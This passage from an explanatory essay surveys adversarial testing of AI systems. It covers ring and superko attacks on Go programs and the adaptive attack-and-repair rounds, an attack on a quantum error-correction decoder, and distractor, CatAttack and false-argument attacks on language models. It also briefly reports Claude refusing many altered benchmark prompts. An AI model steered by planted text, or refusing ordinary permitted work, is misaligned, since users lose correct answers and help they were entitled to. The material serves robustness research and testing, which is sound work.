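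A simpler reading is that M4 and K15 carry the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the ring changes this estimate sharply, and it could plausibly appear at every point of the board. It would change less when the ring was safe anyway, and it could change sign depending on whose turn it was, as these activations do. The control pair doesn't rule this out, because its two boards presumably received similar estimates. A better control would have no ring, but one stone that changes who is winning. If M4 and K15 responded just as strongly to that stone, they wouldn't be specific to rings.

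The next step would be to change the activations. Researchers could run the network on the intact ring, replace M4 and K15 with their values from the broken ring, and check whether the evaluation becomes correct. Quirke and colleagues used swaps like this to show which parts of an adding network carry a particular digit. Even a successful swap in layer 26 would show only that the error passes through these channels. To support Wu's account, researchers would need to find partial counts in earlier layers and show that they keep growing on a ring. If Wu is right, the activations for the intact and broken boards should also begin to diverge at a later layer when the ring is larger, because the counts need more steps to go around it.

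Nobody appears to have published such an analysis, so double counting remains a hypothesis about what the network computes, supported mainly by its behavior. In *Go has been un-solved*, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, reported that a group of researchers had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. She thought it probably wouldn't be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

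### Whether convolution is to blame

The programs first found to be vulnerable were all convolutional, or probably were. One commenter in the thread, gwern, suggested that such networks might be unable to recognise rings in general. If so, training could teach them to avoid rings in one corner, but the weakness would reappear in another. Wu was less sure that a different design would help, and when asked about transformers, he said it could go either way.

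Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into about 100 patches of two by two points. In every layer, attention lets each patch receive information directly from any other patch, not just through its neighbours. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and trained the program only on games against itself.

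They estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, the resulting player was just short of the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. It lost the other after its opponent played the Flying Dagger opening, a known weakness of earlier programs.

The transformer was also vulnerable to attacks on rings. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The team's Go expert also beat the transformer with a ring.

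The original adversary's 2.5% win rate, though small, is informative because that adversary had no chance to adapt to the transformer, whereas the further trained one could have found a weakness that only the transformer has. An adversary that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a professional-level program unless that program shares a weakness with KataGo. The attack on the transformer also worked very well against a smaller convolutional network trained in a similar way for comparison.

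The transformer had only 16 layers, which might be too few to work out how the stones on a full board are connected. Tseng and colleagues checked smaller boards, where this should be easier. The adversary still did well on 13 by 13 boards, and the misjudged 11 by 11 position also came from their tests of this program. They conclude that slightly more depth probably wouldn't help, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. They also cite another team's network that combines convolution with attention. It was more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

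These results show that a program can have the weakness without using convolution. Convolution could still contribute to KataGo's weakness, since two networks can fail on the same positions for different reasons. The project's website goes further and says that the results rule out convolution as the root cause.

A weaker form of Wu's account could also still be true. Attention lets patches exchange information over any distance, but a transformer could still learn to pass counts between nearby patches, because that method works on nearly all the groups it meets. With 16 layers, counts could travel up to 16 patches, or 32 points, which is enough to go round many rings. We don't know whether the transformer does this. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that the network's design leads to double counting, but not the claim that networks learn a method that works for trees and fails for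 rings.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, gwern accepted that the speculation about convolution looked wrong, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Wu replied that it was still an attack on a ring, and that which version an adversary finds is fairly arbitrary. He now emphasized the lack of examples.

### Self-play and the missing examples

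Since convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, though they say the problem could also lie with deep learning more generally. In self-play, two copies of a program with the same blind spots may settle on a way of judging groups that works well when they play each other but fails badly against anyone who plays differently.

Self-play could cause the weakness in two ways. The simpler is that self-play produces too few dangerous rings. Wu argues that fights involving rings vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it. Six such features with three possibilities each would already give 729 kinds of fight. Networks seem to transfer too little of what they learn from ordinary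 fights to fights involving rings, so they would need examples of many different kinds.

The number of examples could still be large, since 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games is 57,000. But Wu gives 0.1% as an upper limit, and he thinks the true share in self-play was much lower. He infers this from how quickly KataGo's predictions changed once a few tenths of a percent of its training games began with rings on the board.

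The other possibility is that self-play also gives the network misleading examples. If both copies of the network overestimate a ring's safety, the attacker may not try to capture it and the defender may not protect it. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and the result appears to confirm the mistaken evaluation. Search can break this cycle only when it happens to find the capture.

Training a strong network on human games, where large rings are also rare, would help show whether the weakness comes from self-play or from the rarity of these rings. If that network also misjudged rings, the weakness wouldn't depend on self-play. If it judged them correctly despite having few examples, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that self-play gives misleading examples.

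A participant in the *Ars Technica article about go* thread suggested toroidal Go as another source of examples. In this variant, opposite edges of the board are joined, so a row of stones that crosses the whole board forms a loop. Loops should therefore be much more common than on an ordinary board, and a program could encounter them regularly while learning by self-play. If it learned to judge them correctly, their rarity on ordinary boards would be the better explanation for the programs' mistakes. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be self-play itself or the kinds of methods these networks learn easily.

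## Repairing the weakness and attacking again

Once a search has found failures, developers can train the model on them and then run a new search against the repaired model, which is called an adaptive attack. This tests whether the model has learned the missing concept or only the examples. A model that has learned only the examples will resist the old attack but fail against the adaptive one, while a model that has learned the concept should resist both the old attack and new variants of it.

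Suppose the developers of the five-column adder train it on sums in which a carry crosses exactly five nines, and it learns to check six columns instead of five. It now gets all such sums right. Its error rate on random sums falls from about one in 44,000 to

$$4 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^6 = 1.8 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about one in 556,000. Both results look like success. But an adversary who adds one more nine to the run, as in 1,239,999,999 + 1,110,000,001, makes the network fail again. The training has moved the shortcut's limit without teaching the rule.

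A failed repair doesn't show why the model missed the concept. The training may have been too short, the examples may have been too similar, or the network may be unable to learn the rule at all, as with the one-layer adders that extra examples didn't fix. A new failure shows that the repair failed only if it involves the same concept, since a model can learn one concept properly and still be wrong about another.

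### KataGo's training on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the ring attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. They added more positions as Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, eventually won none.

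Researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks or their recent predecessors. The table combines Wang and colleagues' results for the May 2023 network with Tseng and colleagues' results for the later networks. A GPU-day is a day on one V100 graphics processor.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Further training of the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
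|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't mean that the repair made KataGo worse. Tseng and colleagues think the last attack took little compute partly because of a faster training schedule and partly because of luck.

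That last attack is the clearest evidence of what KataGo learned from the repair. In February 2024, KataGo's developer had added positions from the adversary that beat the December network to KataGo's training. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary from May 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

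The same adversary also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that network. So the December network already had a weakness with larger rings, and further training on other rings had not removed it.

A person could exploit the larger rings too. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The earlier adversary's attack was much harder to copy. It almost always depended on the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because the repair had blocked other options. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make it work at 512 visits because KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. He finally won by disguising his last threat against the ring as an ordinary attempt to capture a few stones attached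 to it.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tried a much more concentrated repair. They started with the KataGo network from June 2022, before any training on rings. In each round, they trained the network on games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or they had used up the round's computation.

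The repaired program quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds, it could beat every adversary it had trained against. Its training data still included games against all of them, so this result shows that it retained what it had learned but doesn't show that it could handle new kinds of ring.

The adversary from the ninth round, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the program.

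That adversary had developed alongside the program, so the researchers also trained a separate one. They started from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet target rings, and trained it against only the final program. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. It had found another way to capture rings, though no one had directed it to target them.

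This adversary gets the program to build a ring containing "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. The opponent normally can't cut such a joint, because if it plays on one of the two points between the pairs, the defender takes the other. When the ring is nearly surrounded, the adversary threatens to cut a joint and the program makes the usual reply. But that reply fills one of the ring's last two liberties, and the adversary fills the other and captures the whole ring. The program could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were in atari.

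The adversaries from the nine rounds differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. One adversary's inner group was very large, while the last adversary's was usually a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. They estimate that an amateur could defend correctly almost every time.

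### Where attacks became harder

The repairs did make some attacks less effective at high visit counts. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Another new adversary, which starts by passing several times, won 91% of its games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits.

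More training might have overcome this. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deeper search. The ninth-round adversary also won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the program still had weaknesses that a lot of search didn't correct. The repaired programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves with a fixed amount of search.

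At lower search levels, the repair gave little protection. After about 500 GPU-days, the separately trained adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the unrepaired program.

Across the nine rounds, training the program to repair known weaknesses took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Collecting enough different attacks to train on therefore takes a lot of computation.

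The repair may also have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version that had been through all nine rounds.

### The gift exploit

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They trained the same early version of the original adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training took about 6% as much computation as KataGo's. They call its strategy the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

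The attack uses a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a stone next to a group of the adversary's that should be dead. It adds a second stone beside the first, where the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so superko forbids it.
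4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye. The dead group is now permanently safe.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the gift brought a large group back to life. KataGo was probably still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

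KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. He thinks this is because the choice of rule almost never affects the right move. Similar shapes occur in normal games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe and to apply this even in the rare case where the rule reverses the result.

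This resembles the adder's shortcut, but it explains only why the network misses the danger. The gift wouldn't help KataGo even without superko, so there must be another reason why it offers the stones. Pelrine suggests that it does so only when no move elsewhere on the board looks much more valuable. He reproduced the attack against the network with a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift.

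The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a ring. Training on examples also worked quickly. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, but those games only repeated the old attack. The next adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained started from a ring attack, so its results don't show whether a new search for gifts would succeed.

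### What the failed repairs mean

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs still fail to represent rings after training on many examples where they matter, although amateurs learn this feature easily. Wu puts more weight on there being too few examples to cover the huge variety of ring fights. He thinks this leaves the network with many separate flaws, and that each adversary happens to find one or two of them and then stops searching.

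Wu is right that ring fights can be difficult. Even professionals struggle with some races between ordinary groups after a lifetime of study. But this doesn't excuse the failures that the adversaries found, because an amateur can defend against those attacks. Wu accepts that the networks misjudge some positions that people consider simple.

The nine-round experiment also makes it less likely that a shortage of examples alone explains the remaining weakness. Almost a fifth of the new training games were against an adversary that attacks rings, compared with a few tenths of a percent in KataGo's own repair. But these games came from only nine adversaries, each tending to use its own kind of ring, so the examples weren't very varied. The repair was also short, using about 1% as much computation as KataGo's original training. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether broader and longer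 training could teach the concept.

However, "fail to represent" is a claim about the inside of the network, and win rates can't establish it. A network could represent that a group forms a ring and still misjudge the resulting fight. The attacks do show that the repaired programs had no general procedure for judging rings, because they handled familiar kinds well but failed on others that call for the same defence.

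A more direct test of the disagreement would be to generate many kinds of ring fights, train a network on some and hold out the rest. If Wu is right, the network should do better on the held-out kinds as its training covers more variety. If it kept failing on each new kind until it had trained on it, variety alone would look like a poor remedy. In a smaller test of this sort, AlphaZero did poorly on chess fortresses from a family it had not trained on.

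The two sides disagree less about the remedy than about the diagnosis. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to train adversaries. They also suggest training the program against a varied population of opponents, or letting it update itself while someone is trying to exploit it.

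### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to train and now has much larger networks. According to its training website, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, and a strong new network was added to the run in April. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers, and transformer networks followed later in the year. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, claims in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures.

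None of this settles whether the weakness with rings remains. The introduction to Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the new design is not a reason to assume the problem is gone. The best evidence would be an adaptive attack on the current networks, but nobody appears to have published one.

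*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot with the ring strategy after giving it nine stones. That bot used an older network, but the difference shows that we can learn little about a program's worst mistakes from its ordinary strength.

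### A repaired error-correction decoder

Retraining can also appear to work because it makes a model less likely to give a particular answer. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a decoder, a small network that helps correct errors in a quantum computer. The decoder uses the results of a series of checks to predict whether an error has changed the stored information. Ikeda trained an adversary to change the decoder's answer from "no error" to "error" by flipping as few of these results as possible.

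The adversary succeeded on 91.2% of the test cases, with an average of 1.02 flips, mostly of the same bit. Ikeda then retrained the decoder on altered inputs labelled "no error". The old adversary's success rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the repaired decoder, exploited a different bit. The 16.2% measures resistance only to the old attack, and Ikeda gives no overall success rate for the new one.

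The oracle may also mislabel altered inputs. Each input has only eight bits, so there are just 256 possible inputs, and flipping one bit produces another that the quantum computer might produce itself. "Error" could be the best answer to that new input, yet the experiment always counts it as wrong. About 92% of the original data have the label "no error", so a decoder that always gave this answer would score 92% and be immune to the attack. The retrained decoder may have moved partly toward always answering "no error". A tester could check by measuring how many real errors it still detects, and by labeling each altered input with the most common outcome for that input in the original data.

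## Reasoning problems reworded without changing the solution

A language model that knows how to solve a word problem should still solve it when the wording changes but the method stays the same. Researchers reword problems in four main ways. They put new names and numbers into a template, change the order of the premises, add an irrelevant sentence, or use a program to search for a distracting sentence to add. The table shows each change applied to the same problem.

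| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mia has 15 apples. She buys 4 bags of 6 apples, then gives 9 apples to her brother. How many apples does she have now? | 30 |
| New names and numbers | Omar has 23 pencils. He buys 5 boxes of 8 pencils, then gives 12 pencils to his sister. How many pencils does he have now? | 51 |
| Reordered premises | How many apples does Mia have now if she gave 9 to her brother after buying 4 bags of 6, and had 15 before she bought the bags? | 30 |
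| Irrelevant sentence | Mia has 15 apples. She buys 4 bags of 6 apples, then gives 9 apples to her brother, who is 7 years old. How many apples does she have now? | 30 |
| Distractor found by search | Mia has 15 apples. She buys 4 bags of 6 apples, then gives 9 apples to her brother. How many apples does she have now? Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 30 |

Every version takes one multiplication, one addition and one subtraction. But each kind of change can make the test invalid. New numbers can make the answer negative, so the template must not let Omar give away more pencils than he has. Reordering the sentences can change the order of events, and an added sentence may affect the solution.

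Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, tested three small networks built to solve math word problems. On one dataset, the best network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 35.6% when they moved the question to the start of the problem, and to 25.5% when they paraphrased the sentences. For the paraphrases, they tried many combinations and kept one that the network got wrong, so the 25.5% also reflects the strength of the search. Human reviewers judged that about 86% of the altered problems still led to the same equation, and the researchers removed invalid ones by hand.

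### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test problems, possibly because some had appeared in their training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems, showing each model eight worked examples first. For a second set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

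| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered it far more than either. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, which the problem lists, along with the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

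Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often made little difference, although some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models don't reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

### How much of the drop is real

The critics' first objection is that 100 problems give an imprecise score. If a model solves each problem independently with probability $p$, its score on $n$ problems has a standard deviation of

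$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.87$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so Gemma2-9b-it's original score of 87% could be off by 6 or 7 points. That is nearly as large as its entire drop of 7.9 points.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, compared each model's scores on the original and templated problems. They found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the templated problems and one did better. A joint test of seven models, one from each family, gave weak evidence of a general decline.

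Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers can be larger. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original problem has 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that arithmetic errors on the larger numbers in this template would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points. Its measured drop over all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimate is only 0.8 points. We can't tell from one template how much of the overall drop comes from larger numbers.

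Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and checked the numbers across the whole set, which were indeed larger on average. They fitted the model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_t + \beta V + \lambda D$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $u_t$ is how easy template $t$ is, and $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. $D$ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, and is about 3.5 for Mia's problem and 4.0 for Omar's. If $\beta$ is negative, new versions are harder than originals with numbers of similar size.

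Without the term for number size, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Including the term removed the significance for four of them. For five of the eight, the effect also lost significance under all four alternative prompts, which would be odd if the models lacked the ability to reason. However, a non-significant result doesn't show that the drop is zero, and only 100 original problems were available for comparison.

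The results for Gemma2-9b show why accounting for the template matters. Ivanova and colleagues had only overall scores and found no significant drop, but Długosz and colleagues found one by comparing versions of the same problem.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that when only the names change, someone should either solve every version of a problem or fail every version, depending on whether they understand it, so the score should hardly vary. Yet Gemma2-9b's answers did vary between versions of the same problem.

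This variation shows that the model is unreliable, but a model that used the right method and sometimes slipped would vary too. Their data on arithmetic are better evidence of how much slips matter. In Gemma2-9b-it's own solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution has four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy from 95.7% to 93.4%. That is 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop, so arithmetic slips probably explain only part of it.

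### Whether the added clauses are irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on problems with irrelevant clauses, and chance and larger numbers don't explain these results. But the results are open to a different objection, because a reader might reasonably wonder why the kiwi problem mentions the small kiwis if they count like the rest.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection. The original clauses aren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. With only the 117 accepted clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, drops indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted about 36% of the clauses, and the drops were again indistinguishable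 from zero.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the version tested was already available for the 2024 study. The model's improvement can't come from newer training, so ambiguous clauses probably caused much of its original drop.

But the audit may also have removed valid counterexamples. In one rejected clause, the items were on sale for €12 each "last month". If the question asks for today's cost, most people would ignore last month's price, and o1-preview failed to ignore this kind of detail in the problem about Liam's bill. A language model that judges relevance may reject exactly the clauses that mislead language models. People should judge relevance instead, preferably without knowing which clauses caused failures. The accepted set is also small, so if 2 of 117 problems failed because of the clause, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

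### CatAttack

People wrote or generated the clauses above without checking which ones worked. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that cause errors. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Querying it thousands of times is slow and expensive, so they ran the search, CatAttack, on the cheaper DeepSeek V3:

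1. Take a problem that V3 solves. It solved 1,618 of a sample of 2,000.
2. Have GPT-4o add text before or after the problem.
3. Check whether the problem still means the same, and have GPT-4o revise it if not.
4. Give the new version to V3, and have another model compare V3's answer with the correct one.
5. Stop if the answer is wrong. Otherwise go back to step 2, for at most 20 rounds.

The search succeeded on 574 problems, or 35%. R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of these. In a manual check, only 60% of the altered problems had kept their meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. Roughly 55 of the 114 were therefore valid failures.

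From these they picked three additions that can follow any problem: a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They then used 225 problems to test R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the additions and 4.5% with them. The smaller model's error rate rose from 2.8% to 8.0%.

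These higher rates count a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail instead of one. If R1 makes independent errors 1.5% of the time, the chance of at least one in three plain attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, so the threefold increase could have occurred even if the additions had no effect. But repeated errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, which would lower the figures expected by chance, so the additions may still have had a real effect. A fair comparison would give the model three attempts at each plain problem.

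The results for single additions are better evidence. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The fact about cats left it unchanged, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. Each rate comes from 225 problems with six attempts each, so doubling means about 40 errors instead of 20, and a few difficult problems could account for many of them.

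The additions also made some answers longer. The table gives the share of answers that exceeded a given multiple of the original answer's length.

| Length of answer | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original | 42.2% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Over 2 times the original | 32.5% | 16.2% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Over 4 times the original | 15.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

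A reasoning model's answers to the same problem vary in length, so these figures need to be compared with repeated attempts at the original problem.

### Losing the thread and deferring to the text

Unlike the fact about cats, the added question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" suggests an answer. A model that fails after reading it may have lost track of the problem or taken the suggestion seriously. Rajeev and colleagues give the example of a problem about Jim's and Bob's weights, where they report that the model's answer changed from 171.43 to 160. The correct answer is 160, so they may have printed the two numbers in the wrong order. If so, the model moved from the right answer to one close to the suggested 175.

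Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) studied a clear case of deference in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*. They asked one language model to write arguments for a false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5. They then placed each argument before the question to a second model, and kept the arguments that led it to give the false answer. In one successful argument, the first model wrote that 2 + 2 equals 4, that the next step is to set 4 equal to 5, and that the result is therefore 5.

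Such arguments worked to some extent on every model tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Getting a model to give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer. This indicates that the models deferred to the argument, because confusion alone would not lead them to the specific error it proposed. Training on such arguments made a model more resistant but not fully robust.

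These 2023 models could add single digits, so the failures are weak evidence about their arithmetic ability. The same is true when a model gives in to a user who insists on a wrong total.

A model's wrong answers can help a tester work out why it failed. Suppose the tester adds "Could the answer be around 40?" to Mia's problem. If the model repeatedly answers 40, it is probably deferring to the suggestion. If its wrong answers are scattered, it has more likely lost track of the problem. If the tester instead adds that five of the apples Mia bought are a bit small and the model answers 25, it has probably read the clause as a reason to leave those five out.

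The test is easier to interpret when the prompt explicitly tells the model which text to ignore. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts the attacker's text between two markers and tells the model to ignore everything between them. One of the attacker's goals is to make the model answer 42 whatever the problem is. Because the instruction rules out the possibility that the text is relevant, an answer of 42 shows that the model followed the text despite being told to ignore it.

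### Telling a real drop from noise

The most efficient test compares each problem with its own reworded version. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number where the model solves only the original, and $c$ the number where it solves only the new version. The drop in accuracy and its 95% confidence interval are approximately

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad d \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

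*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 original and modified problems from GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. This fits $b = 18$ and $c = 5$, which gives

$$0.013 \pm \frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{23 - 0.169} \approx 0.013 \pm 0.009,$$

or a drop of between 0.4 and 2.2 points. Without the pairing, if accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.7%, the interval would run from a gain of 0.7 points to a drop of 3.3. Pairing narrows it because the problems that the model solves in both forms, or in neither, no longer add noise.

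The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but versions of the same template tend to fail together. If each template has $m$ versions whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the interval widens by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.38, and the interval for Haiku 4.5 would run from about 0 to 2.6 points. A tester can also resample whole templates with replacement many times and measure how much the drop varies. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* and Długosz and colleagues both do this.

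Trying each version of a problem once can't show whether the rewording caused a failure, because the model may be inconsistent. If it solves a problem 90% of the time in either form, it will solve the original and fail the new version in 9% of comparisons. To find real counterexamples, the tester should submit both forms perhaps 20 times each. A model that solves the original 19 times and the new version twice is having trouble with the new wording. If the tester found that wording by searching through many candidates, attempts from the search shouldn't count towards the 20, because the search will have selected some wordings that the model failed by chance.

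### Which failures have gone

The large score drops of 2024 have mostly disappeared in current models. New names and numbers lowered the score of Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by about one point, and clearly irrelevant clauses lowered its score and Opus 4.6's by at most two points. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average score by no more than 0.5 points. GPT-5.4's score fell 2.1 points with reasoning off but changed by at most 0.6 points with reasoning on. The irrelevant text didn't consistently lengthen the reasoning. At the medium setting, GPT-5.5 used 255 reasoning tokens per answer with the text and 277 without it.

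That paper's main point is that a steady average can hide changes on individual questions. If 30 answers in 1,000 become wrong and 27 become right, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. Some answers would also change if the tester repeated the original question, so this test needs repeated attempts too.

Heavier changes to the text still reduce some models' accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed alterations to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The strongest commercial models mostly remained accurate, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, which is not a reasoning error. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and 100% on some alterations. Several of these models also became less accurate on later problems when they solved several unrelated problems in a row, which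 suggests that earlier reasoning can interfere with later reasoning.

The audited clauses and the 13 alterations were not found by searching against the model under test. A harder test would be to run CatAttack's search directly on a current reasoning model, have people check that each addition is irrelevant, and compare the error rate with the rate over the same number of attempts at the unaltered problems.

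## Reasoning problems changed so that the familiar solution fails

A model that has memorised a method for each familiar type of problem can pass most rewording tests, because the method still works when only the names and numbers change. A stronger test changes a well-known problem slightly so that the memorised method gives a wrong answer.

In an old puzzle, a farmer wants to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and only one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. He needs at least seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and takes the goat over again.

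Now suppose the tester replaces the sentence about eating with "None of them will harm the others." The farmer no longer has to bring the goat back, so five crossings are enough. A model that still answers seven has probably used the remembered solution.

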